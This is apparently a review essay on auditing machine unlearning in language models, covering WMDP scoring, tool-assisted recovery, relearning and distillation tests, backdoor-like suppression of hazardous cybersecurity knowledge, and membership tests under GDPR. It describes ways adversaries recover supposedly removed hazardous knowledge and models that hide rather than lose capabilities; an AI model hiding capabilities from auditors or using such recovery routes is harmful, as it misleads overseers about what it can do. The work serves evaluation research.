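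The audit is better at describing behaviour than at explaining it. Its refusal label covers explicit refusals, changes of subject and claims not to know, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that has learned to say it doesn't know. The broad-answer model has a high refusal rate partly because changes of subject count as refusals. Balbastre and colleagues also took only the most probable answer to each prompt, and they warn that random sampling may reveal facts that this test misses. Even if the 60 prompts are independent and the labels are perfect, finding no leaks for one person would only put an upper bound of 5% on the leak rate.

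To distinguish inability from refusal, an auditor can compare the model with one that never had the knowledge or skill, and measure its success rate both on all tasks and on only those it attempts. It also helps to use tasks that don't invite a refusal, such as finding the mistake in a pupil's completed sums. But a model could have learned to fail at these too, and the answer format can change the result considerably.

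### What WMDP accuracy can show

WMDP's testing software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so the model cannot refuse in words. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes the resulting accuracy as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". But Li and colleagues, who created the benchmark, caution that a model may know more than these probabilities reveal, and that unlearning may leave hazardous knowledge in place.

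Guessing also complicates the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

On this simple assumption, RMU reduced the share of biosecurity answers that Zephyr-7B knew from 52% to 8%. The remaining 8% is too large to be just noise. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the number of biosecurity questions as 1,273, so guessing would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the model's accuracy of 31.2% after RMU is about five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference could reflect surviving hazardous knowledge, ordinary biology, or clues in the wording of the options. Testing a model that had never learned the hazardous material would help to distinguish these explanations.

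Practical ability involves more than choosing the right answer to a question. Li and colleagues based the questions on the stages of an attack, which in cybersecurity are gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and preparing the means to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. Each question tests a piece of knowledge about this process, but none requires the model to carry out the whole process. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning needed to put the pieces together. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 20-step attack in only about 12% of attempts, assuming that the steps are independent and it can't correct its mistakes.

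According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score means that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Their evidence includes 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is useful evidence that RMU's effect extends to more dangerous knowledge. But the private questions came from the same project and had the same format, and with only 122 of them, a model that was guessing could easily score 8 points above or below 25%. The paper also cites the experiment as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, which goes too far because the experiment tested no practical task.

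A direct test gives the model a practical task, such as breaking into an isolated practice computer, and checks whether it succeeds. Li and colleagues object that such tests cover only a few routes to harm, so failing them doesn't show that a model is safe in general. They also note that developers often keep these tests private, which makes it harder for other researchers to improve them. Their objection is a good reason to use practical tasks alongside WMDP, which covers many topics and is easy to run. Practical tasks are still needed to show whether a model can use what it knows. A claim that a model can no longer carry out attacks needs support from several kinds of practical task, because a low WMDP score is only indirect evidence.

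### The model and its tools

A model that has lost the ability to add may still be able to write "print(46 + 39)" and run it. Whether it passes an addition test then depends on whether the auditor lets it run code. The model's weights are the same either way, but with code execution the auditor is testing the model and the code interpreter together.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for factual knowledge. They applied several unlearning methods to Qwen-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on RWKU's forget set with and without tools such as web search. They also tested a second training stage, which uses GRPO in simulated environments to discourage the model from looking up the forgotten facts. The scores measure how much of the reference answers the model reproduces, so a lower score means more forgetting.

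| Method | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.7 | 74.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Training to refuse | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, every unlearned model reproduced more of the answers than the original model did without tools. Unlearning still had some effect, since the original model with tools scored higher than any of the unlearned models. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, NPO reduced the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8.

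This recovery doesn't show that the data still influence the weights. A model retrained without the forget set could also look up the facts, so an auditor checking a data-deletion claim should compare the model with a retrained one that has the same tools. But if the purpose is to keep users from getting dangerous help, the source of the knowledge matters little, and the auditor should test the model with the tools users will have.

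The second stage leaves the tools in place. For questions about the target, it gives the highest reward for refusing safely or giving an uninformative answer, and it penalises searches for the forgotten fact even if they find nothing. The lower scores therefore show that the model is less willing to look for or repeat the information, not that it is unable to. Chen and colleagues assume that an adversary may choose both the prompts and the tools, so an auditor would need to try combinations that the second stage didn't include.

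An auditor testing a model that uses tools must also decide where to look for evidence of the capability. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. They placed invented personal details in the model's weights, its prompt, or a store of documents it could search, then looked for those details in six places: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' results, the retrieved documents, the final answer and a summary they asked for afterwards. In one example, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date remained in the result of a database lookup.

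When the details were in the prompt or the document store, the agents exposed them on 22% to 86% of queries, while tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE found no leak. Those tests examine what the weights contain, and editing the weights can't delete a document from a database. The high rates are failures of the deployed system, not evidence that unlearning left the details in the weights. Yu and colleagues also tested twenty published methods on details stored in the weights, and none demonstrably removed them. The researchers credit a method with forgetting only if the agent remains usable.

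The same approach works for a skill. An agent may work out in its reasoning that 46 + 39 is 85 and then reply that it can't do arithmetic. An auditor who reads only the reply will wrongly record a failure.

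## Does failing every test question mean the capability is gone?

A model trained to unlearn addition might get 3,000 new sums wrong, in every wording, language and format the auditor tries, and still contain nearly everything it needs to do addition. Suppressing a skill can produce exactly the same answers as removing it, even though suppression leaves the support for the skill in the weights.

Two models could reply "I don't know" to every sum for different reasons. The first computes the correct answer in its middle layers but replaces it in its last ones, while the second was never trained on sums. An auditor who reads only the replies can't tell them apart, however many questions they ask. A little further training could reveal the difference, because it might stop the first from replacing its answers, while the second would have to learn to add.

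How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers and lets nobody retrain it, reliable suppression may be enough to keep its users safe. If the company publishes the weights or offers customers fine-tuning, it no longer controls how the model is changed. Adversaries can often recover supposedly removed knowledge, according to Suslik, Shafran and Geva's *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) and Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

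### The same answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared two such models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one, the reference, on the retain set alone. For the other, they took a model trained on both the retain set and the forget set, and fine-tuned it to imitate the reference's output probabilities. The imitator behaved almost identically to the reference, so it would have passed nearly any test based on answers. But when the team trained both models on the forgotten capability, the imitator learned it much faster.

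Imitation training alone doesn't explain why the first imitator regained the capability so quickly. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same reference, then learned the capability much more slowly. The retain set doesn't explain the speed either, because the reference had also trained on it. The first imitator's weights must have kept something from the forget set that its outputs no longer showed. This may not have been the whole skill, since a good internal representation of numbers, for example, would also make addition easier to relearn.

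One of the researchers offers an explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the project. Most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure behind the capability stays in place. Further training can then reconnect the questions to that structure, which is easier than building a new one.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

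An earlier experiment estimated how much knowledge survives. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test with four steps:

1. Apply an unlearning method to a set of facts.
2. Split the facts into two groups, so that nobody could work out the second group from the first.
3. Train the unlearned model on the first group.
4. Ask it about the second group, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy before unlearning.

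The split makes the result informative. If the auditor trained the model on a fact and then asked about it, a correct answer would show only that the model had just learned that fact. When the test facts are independent of the training facts, training can teach the model to answer this kind of question again, but it can't supply the answers.

Deeb and Roger's *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights* includes a dataset whose facts are almost perfectly independent of one another. It consists of randomly generated names, each with a random year of birth, so learning that one invented person was born in 1961 doesn't help a model guess when another was born. No model could already know these facts, so the researchers first had to teach them by fine-tuning. The other three datasets didn't need this step.

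Real facts are harder to separate into independent training and test sets. A model that learns when a war began can better guess the date of one of its battles. If the training facts contain such clues, the model infers some of the answers it appears to recover. Deeb and Roger built new datasets and modified existing ones to prevent this.

They tested gradient ascent, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For every method, the extra training returned accuracy on the second group of facts to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, as long as the facts came from pretraining and the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

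An accuracy ratio of 88% overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to both scores. Suppose the questions have four options and the original model gets 60% right. Under the simple guessing assumption used earlier for WMDP, that score corresponds to knowledge of about 47% of the answers. A score of 52.8% after the extra training is 88% of the original accuracy, but it corresponds to knowledge of about 37% of the answers, or roughly four-fifths of the original knowledge. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25%, for a ratio of 42%. The correction weakens the finding somewhat, but most of the knowledge was still in the weights before the extra training.

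Both conditions on the result matter. A method that wrecks the whole model might well leave nothing to recover, but nobody would want to use that model. The 88% also doesn't cover facts taught in a later round of fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger examined separately. Chew and colleagues' comparison of invented and real landmarks supports this separation, since unlearning removed the invented ones far more quickly.

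The design doesn't carry over directly to a skill. Birth years are independent of one another, but sums aren't, and a model that trains on 47 + 38 gets better at 46 + 39. If an unlearned model trains on 50 worked sums and then adds correctly, it might have recovered the skill or learned it afresh. The auditor needs to give the same lessons to a model that never had the skill, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

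| Accuracy on new sums | No extra training | After 50 worked sums | After 500 worked sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 3% | 81% | 97% |
| Model trained from the start without additions | 3% | 8% | 60% |

The quantity of interest is the unlearned model's improvement beyond what the lessons taught the other model:

$$\text{excess recovery} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

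U is the unlearned model's accuracy and R is the other model's. After training on 50 sums, the excess is 73 points, which is strong evidence that the unlearned model had kept much of what it needed. After 500 sums, the excess falls to 37 points because the other model has by then learned a good deal of addition. A short training run therefore separates the two models better than a long one.

### The right answer without the letters

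Auditors can sometimes find suppressed knowledge without training the model. Shone and Dunlap, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

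Their test used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers, whereas the standard scoring compares the letters A to D. According to the news site Infobae, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance.

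On a multiple-choice question about 47 + 38, a model might choose the letter for 75, yet give the text "85" a probability of 0.004 and each of the other options less than 0.001. The correct answer would rank first among the options, but a user who asked for the sum would hardly ever see it. The ranking is evidence of what the model has kept, but it is little help in predicting what the model would answer.

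"Most of the questions" is a higher bar than it may seem, because the original models presumably got some of their answers right by luck. Zephyr-7B scored 44% on these questions before RMU. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 25% of all the answers, which is only 58% of the ones it got right. Suppose an unlearned version kept a share r of that knowledge and guessed again on the rest. It would rank the correct answer first on a share

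$$0.58r + 0.25(1 - 0.58r) \approx 0.25 + 0.43r$$

of the questions the original got right. To exceed one half, r has to be at least 0.58. A model could keep half of its knowledge and not be among the 14.

The calculation could also err in the other direction. A model that has forgotten a fact may still pick the correct answer more often than chance because that answer is phrased more naturally than the others. Testing a model that never learned the material would show how often this happens. Without that comparison, the count of 14 is somewhat uncertain.

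The remaining nine models hadn't necessarily lost the knowledge. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026) reports that for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of these questions. These models would have failed both a test based on the answer letters and one based on the answer text, yet experiments on their internal signals showed that much of the knowledge was still there.

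### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap give two explanations, each for a different group of methods. The methods with the best scores on the standard test seem to work like a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears, in this case text about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text than before, but still respond weakly to other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.

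The other group consists of gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR, which is designed to withstand later retraining. In these models, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and disappear near the final layer. The damage affects ordinary text as well as text about cybersecurity.

Neither explanation involves the model refusing to answer. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, looked for refusal in models after unlearning on WMDP's biosecurity material. Among versions made with six methods, it found only one with a clean internal refusal signal. An auditor who separates refusals from wrong answers, as a direct test should, can therefore still mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge.

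The backdoor explanation could also account for a good unlearning score on held-out questions. When a method trained on one set of documents makes the model fail questions about other facts in the same subject, forgetting may have spread through the subject, or the model may have learned to recognise the subject and disrupt its own calculations. Held-out questions can show whether the model has only learned to fail on a list of prompts, but they can't distinguish forgetting a topic from learning to fail on it.

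Shone and Dunlap also suggest that a method which actually erased hazardous information might do poorly on today's tests. Unlearning trains on a limited collection of documents, and a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity facts that the collection leaves out. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), adds that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so deleting one fact can damage other facts. Shone and Dunlap propose keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start of training, so that developers don't have to extract it later.

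This is a reasonable reading of the 23 models, but the study covers only public research models and none of Anthropic's commercial systems. It also didn't test whether any of the 14 could help someone carry out a cyberattack, which takes more than recognising the right answer among four. The business magazine Inc. Russia points out that the study doesn't prove complete removal is impossible, since the results concern particular models and methods.

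### Attempts at actual removal

If the old weights are the problem, a developer can stop using them, which is the main proposal of Lee, Foote and colleagues. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method to a model, which becomes the teacher. A student model then starts from random weights and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on a large amount of text, a process called distillation. If the teacher's outputs don't show its ability to add, the student isn't trained on addition and doesn't acquire the structure hidden in the teacher's weights.

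But the teacher has to hide the ability thoroughly. If it still gets 41% of sums right in French, the student can learn to add in French. Even a teacher that never gives a right answer might pass on some of the skill. Suppose that after "47 + 38 =" it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.97, "85" a probability of 0.01, and every other number much less. A student that matches these probabilities closely will also rank 85 above the other numbers. Shone and Dunlap found this pattern in 14 of their models, so before using a teacher for distillation, an auditor should check how it ranks possible answers as well as which answers it gives.

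The larger drawback is that training a student from random weights takes almost as much compute as training a new model. The same paper proposes a version that needs less compute, UNDO, in which the student starts as a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. More randomness makes the capability harder to bring back, but the student needs more training to recover its other abilities. One commenter on the Alignment Forum called UNDO's results surprisingly negative and said they would have predicted much better ones.

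A more basic objection in the same discussion was that the unlearned teacher may be unnecessary. A developer could label a small amount of data, train a classifier to recognise the unwanted material, and use the original model as the teacher everywhere else. The classifier's output would determine when the student skips a word or learns from noise. On this view the unlearned teacher is also a kind of classifier, since its main job is to avoid teaching the student the unwanted material. Either way, the protection comes from starting the student with fresh weights and never teaching it that material.

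*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods for removing knowledge from a model's existing weights and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much. It argues that this happens because unlearning mostly disrupts the model's focus on the keywords that support the right answer. If the disruption is confined to those words, restoring the focus brings back the answer, but if it extends to the whole prompt, the model forgets far more than it should.

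Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to escape this dilemma by making the changes more selective. Before calculating an unlearning update, their method finds the patterns that many different texts share and removes them. If v is one such shared pattern, written as a vector of length 1, and g is the model's internal signal, the method keeps only

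$$g' = g - (g \cdot v)\,v$$

In two dimensions, if g = (5, 1) and v = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 1). The large part that the fact shares with everything else is removed, so the update acts on the small part specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang claim that this removes knowledge robustly without harming general performance. Suslik and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is in the embedding layer, which turns each word into the numbers that the rest of the network uses. Their method directly edits this layer, which earlier methods had largely ignored.

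These results count against the claim that unlearning can only suppress capabilities. But they come from each method's own developers, who have to show that recovery fails, and that is much harder than showing that it succeeds.

### When the test teaches the model

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticizes the evidence for hidden knowledge, arguing that researchers have been too quick to conclude that unlearning is shallow. Its main objection is that some tests put substantial new information into the model, and so may teach it what they are supposed to detect. If a model has truly lost the ability to add, and an auditor trains it on 500 worked sums to see whether the skill comes back, it may well come back because the training has just taught the model to add.

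The paper also shows that results vary greatly with the task. The same unlearned model can appear to have lost knowledge when it answers in one format and kept it when it answers in another, so a conclusion from one kind of test may not hold for another. Some tests also respond to incidental cues that have little to do with the knowledge being tested. Existing evaluations may therefore overstate or understate the success of unlearning. The paper recommends that tests add as little information as possible and that auditors choose tasks that suit the use they care about.

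The objection that retraining may teach the model the answers is strong against any test that retrains a model on the material it was meant to forget and then asks about that same material. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger's test, because the facts they ask about don't appear in the training and can't be guessed from it. Lee, Foote and colleagues gave a reference model the same training, which controls for whatever the training taught. The objection doesn't apply to Shone and Dunlap's figure of 14 out of 23, which involved no training.

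The point about formats applies to all of them, and most of all to Shone and Dunlap, whose result is itself a difference between two formats. Which format deserves more weight depends on the claim. If a developer says that the knowledge has been removed from the model, one sound test that finds it refutes the claim, even if many other tests miss it. If the developer says only that users can't get the knowledge in conversation, the auditor should test conversations, and how the model ranks answers that nobody sees matters less.

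*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that the answer format explains the low accuracy of some models on WMDP's biosecurity questions. One of its measures reads the choice from the model's written reply. When the reply has the wrong format and no choice can be read, that measure assigns the chance score of 25%. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are unreadable and 80% of the rest are correct. Its score is then

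$$0.9 \times 25\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 30.5\%$$

which looks like nearly complete forgetting. The model has certainly lost the ability to answer in the expected way, but the score contains almost no information about its biology.

### Which recovered answers are genuine

An answer that reappears after some intervention may be a lucky guess. Suppose an unlearned model gets 25 of 100 four-option questions right, and 55 after further training on other facts. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows 40 answers and gets 15 of the other 60 right by chance. More than a quarter of its correct answers would be guesses, and the auditor couldn't tell which ones. Asking each question again with the options reordered would help, because a model that knows the answer should keep choosing it.

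Allowing many attempts makes guessing a bigger problem. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning*, another LessWrong study, reports that a model made to forget with a method called LUNAR answered about 5% of the forgotten questions correctly on one attempt, and about 30% at least once in 16 attempts. If every question had the same independent 5% chance on each attempt, the model would have answered 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, at least once. The lower figure suggests that the successes were concentrated on certain questions. This could be because the model kept some facts and lost others, or because some questions are easier to guess. To tell which, an auditor would have to give a model that had never learned the facts 16 attempts at the same questions.

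Telling a model which of its attempts were right reveals even more about the answers. If the answer is one of 100 possible years and the model may try 16 different ones, it will find the right year 16% of the time by guessing. If it then trains on the successes, it will answer those questions correctly, which will look like recovered knowledge. So an auditor who uses this kind of feedback should measure recovery on questions for which the model received no feedback.

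A model that has completely forgotten a fact can still give the correct answer some probability. In *Reversing Unlearning with Compression Techniques*, which uses TOFU's fictitious authors, a comparison model trained without the forgotten authors gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.104. An unlearned model that rises from 0.02 to 0.10 has therefore only reached the level of a model that never knew the facts, although measured from zero the rise would look like the start of a recovery. Because the authors are invented, pretraining can't account for any recovery.

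Another control is to train the unlearned model on something unrelated to the forgotten subject, such as French cooking. If its accuracy on the forgotten questions then returns, the new training can't have supplied the answers. The auditor should also give the original model the same training and test it in the same formats, since a new format can raise or lower any model's score. *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models* includes unrelated training among its tests.

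A failed attempt at recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one. The auditor may have chosen poor settings or trained the model too little. Gradient ascent can also damage an unlearned model so badly that it is slow to learn anything. To check for this, the auditor can teach both the unlearned model and the reference model a new skill, such as a made-up code for the days of the week. If the unlearned model struggles with the code as well, its slow progress on addition is not evidence that it has lost addition in particular.

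## Which removal claims can membership tests support in practice?

Membership tests can support the claim that a model no longer reveals whose records it was trained on. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a language model on letters to its patients, and one patient, Ana, asks the clinic to delete hers. Anyone who can establish that the model was trained on her letter learns that she was a patient. A membership test measures this risk, while tests of the model's abilities are little help. If a strong membership test could identify Ana's letter as training data before unlearning and can't do so afterwards, the clinic has good evidence that the model no longer reveals she was a patient, at least to attackers with no better test.

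### Erasure under Article 17

Article 17 of the GDPR sets out the right to erasure, with exceptions, for example when keeping the data is in the public interest. It doesn't prescribe a membership test or any other statistical test. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as the data, but that this reading is still debated. A good membership score may support the clinic's account of how it handled Ana's request, but regulators and courts decide whether the clinic has complied.

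Ana's reasons for asking also matter. If she objects that the clinic used her letter without her consent, her complaint is about the training, and changing the model's answers may not address it. Bogen and colleagues cite a contrasting case, a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain links from its search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. That remedy resembles suppression, and a training membership test could not check it.

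Even when privacy is the only concern, a membership test covers only part of it. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model from scratch without one person's data, but the model has still learned from many similar people. If a user types in the person's address and other details, the model may correctly infer something about their health. In Ana's case, a membership test could correctly find no trace of her letter, yet the model could generalize from other patients' letters and reveal what she wanted to hide.

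The clinic also has to find everything that concerns Ana. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures or pictures with the person in the background. If a letter to Ana's brother mentions her treatment and the clinic overlooks it, testing her own letter won't reveal the mistake.

A membership test also can't establish that the clinic carried out the deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, point out that different datasets can produce the same model, so a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the weights. They conclude that an auditor can check only whether the company ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Their objection is strongest against proofs based on one finished model and weaker against definitions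 that compare distributions of models, but an auditor usually receives only one model and can't observe a distribution. Statistical audits such as the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues can refute a claimed guarantee but can't prove it.

### Retained, forgotten or never seen

Researchers also use membership scores as evidence that an unlearning method works. SVELA (Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers) was a competition at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Each team received unlearned models and questions about fictional people, and had to predict whether a model had kept the answer, unlearned it or never seen it. With three options, teams didn't have to classify every unlearned example as a member or a non-member.

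The organisers fine-tuned Llama-3 models with one and three billion parameters on questions and answers in Italian, Spanish, French and German, then applied five unlearning methods. The first task was to remove everything about a person, and the second was to remove single facts, such as someone's email address, while keeping others, such as the details of their career.

In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues looked for the attention heads that mattered most for each of the three groups. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. They trained a classifier on signals from these heads and other parts of the network. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli used simple statistics of the scores a model gives to possible next words.

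The results below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the three groups. A group's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's guesses for that group that are correct.

| | Whole person, 1B model | Whole person, 3B model | Single fact, 1B model | Single fact, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
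| Eraserhead | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| MALTO | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 |

(MALTO's last figure is the average of its scores for the five unlearning methods. The paper's abstract gives 0.323.)

Both entries beat the baseline, but neither did much better than random guessing. If 16% of the examples are forgotten, someone who guesses each group at random, as often as it occurs, finds 16% of the forgotten examples, and 16% of their "forgotten" guesses are right, for an F1 of 0.16. Each group's F1 equals its share of the examples, and the three shares add up to 1, so the average F1 is about 1/3.

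These low scores aren't evidence that the unlearning succeeded. After perfect unlearning, no classifier could tell forgotten facts from unseen ones, but a good one would still recognise the retained facts. If it recognised all of them and guessed in proportion on the rest, its F1 would be 1 for retained facts and would sum to 1 across the other two classes, giving a macro F1 of (1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The scores are much lower than that, so the classifiers probably had trouble even with facts the models were supposed to keep.

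Both teams also did worse on single facts than on whole people. Berta and Cerquitelli attribute the difference to averaging, since several questions about one person give a steadier signal than one question. So an auditor will find it harder to check that a model has lost Ana's address than that it has lost everything about her.

Neither paper claims to show that a model has lost a skill. Munis and colleagues present their method as a way to predict which group an example belongs to. Berta and Cerquitelli call their statistics a useful signal for checking unlearning, but caution that the patterns may not correspond to the mechanisms that cause forgetting.

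### A membership score in a methods paper

In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) use membership scores as secondary evidence. Their method, SRAGU, makes most of its changes in layers whose weights look stable. They judge it mainly by how closely its predictions on the forgotten examples match those of a retrained model. They also report a membership AUC, with 0.5 as the ideal, as a "complementary leakage signal". Their claims of close agreement with retraining and less leakage about membership are both about data.

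Their results also illustrate why a model that agrees with a retrained model on forgotten examples may not agree with it on new ones. When they deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the largest difference between the SRAGU and retrained models' predictions on any forgotten picture was 0.145, on a scale from 0 to 2. Yet SRAGU's accuracy on the test set was 63.3%, compared with 76.4% for the retrained model. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the same table lists a difference of 0.112 between the retrained model and itself, which should be zero.

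### How a score can become a false assurance

Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a model for 300 papers about modifying viruses, and a membership test on those papers then gives an AUC of 0.51. The technical report describes the result accurately. A summary for managers shortens it to "the model has forgotten the virology papers". A safety reviewer takes this to mean that the model can't help with the work the papers describe, and the company publishes the weights partly for that reason.

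Nobody in this scenario lied, and each statement resembles the one before it. But the test included no virology task, and the model may have kept the skill, as in the addition example. None of the papers discussed so far documents a release that happened this way, so it is a risk rather than an established pattern.

Authors use "unlearning" to mean both removing the influence of training examples and removing capabilities, sometimes in the same paragraph, which makes the two easier to confuse. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) say that machine unlearning addresses GDPR deletion requests, copyrighted text, hazardous knowledge and misinformation. Their experiments measure something narrower, such as the probability of the original answers and how closely the model's replies match them. Policy documents also describe unlearning in terms of capabilities. Bogen and colleagues quote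 a 2024 international report on AI safety, which states that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". A manager who has read that sentence could easily mistake a membership score for evidence that a capability has been removed.

A more careful summary would say what was tested, for example "a membership test could not distinguish these 300 papers from similar papers the model was not trained on". This is clumsier, but a reviewer is much less likely to mistake it for a statement about what the model can do.

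### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that this kind of confusion affects unlearning research and policy more generally. They say that removing data and suppressing outputs can't substitute for each other, because a suppressed model may still contain the data's influence, and a model trained without the data may produce similar outputs anyway.

Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, such as ones taken at Disney World. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, the model can draw something that a court might consider substantially similar to the copyrighted character. A perfect membership test would correctly report that Disney's own pictures were not in the training data,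 but that would not help a company worried about what the model draws.

Deleting more data could make such drawings less likely, but Bogen and colleagues see no principled place to stop. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might remove the official pictures, then pictures of people in Halloween costumes, then comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Filtering the model's outputs avoids some of the damage these deletions would cause, but the filter has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains information about him.

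A user can also put the missing information back through the prompt. If a model no longer knows a recipe but can still reason about chemistry, the user can paste in the recipe and ask for an explanation of the difficult steps. Or the user may need only one harmless-looking detail to complete a dangerous plan, and no change to the model can control everything people do with its answers.

The paper's mostly conceptual argument shows that an output can remain possible after removal, but not how likely it will be. A large reduction in that likelihood may be worthwhile for safety, and requiring a guarantee would rule out nearly every other safeguard too. Bogen and colleagues accept that imperfect methods can be useful, and suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. To show that it did, a developer still has to state whether it tried to remove data or suppress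 outputs, and test for the one it tried.

### What an audit can reveal about other people

An audit that protects Ana may expose another patient. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove a version of this for auditors who can only send queries to a model and read its answers. They suppose that a dishonest company makes only a fraction η of the change that unlearning requires:

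$$\theta_\eta = \theta + \eta\,\Delta$$

Here θ is the original weights and Δ is the full change, so η = 1 is honest unlearning and η = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The auditor follows the rules but also wants to know whether another record, z, is in the retained data.

The auditor answers both questions by looking for small differences in the model's replies. For a query x, their approximate sizes are

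$$\text{honest or cheating:}\;\; \frac{1-\eta}{n}\,\big|\langle h_x, G\rangle\big| \qquad\qquad z \text{ in or out:}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\langle h_x, g_z\rangle\big|$$

where n is the number of training examples, h_x measures how sensitive the answer is to the weights, G is the forgotten records' combined pull on the weights, and g_z is the pull of z alone. (All three vectors are rescaled by the curvature of the loss.) The auditor's choice of query affects only h_x. If g_z points in much the same direction as G, a query that exposes cheating therefore also reveals something about z. In the clinic's case, z could be a letter to another patient with a history like Ana's.

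If ρ is the cosine of the angle between g_z and G, the strength of the link is

$$\kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_z\rVert}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

Let α be the probability that the audit passes a cheating company and α′ the probability that it fails an honest one. The auditor's advantage in guessing whether z was in the data, β, then satisfies

$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha') - \text{error terms}$$

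With κ = 0.2 and both error rates at 5%, the first part is 0.18. An auditor with an advantage of 0.18 would guess correctly 59% of the time if z was equally likely to be in or out of the data. Tang and colleagues report a κ of about 0.2 for the most exposed record when the forget set is at most a tenth of the data.

The proof assumes that the training loss is convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that unlearning is a single calculated step, that the answers contain random noise, and that the auditor can't tailor the queries to z. The bound is weak for most records, because their ρ was close to zero in the experiments. The formula also looks stronger than it is if its error terms are left out. The main one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but so does a single record's effect on the answers, so the error can be as large as the leak.

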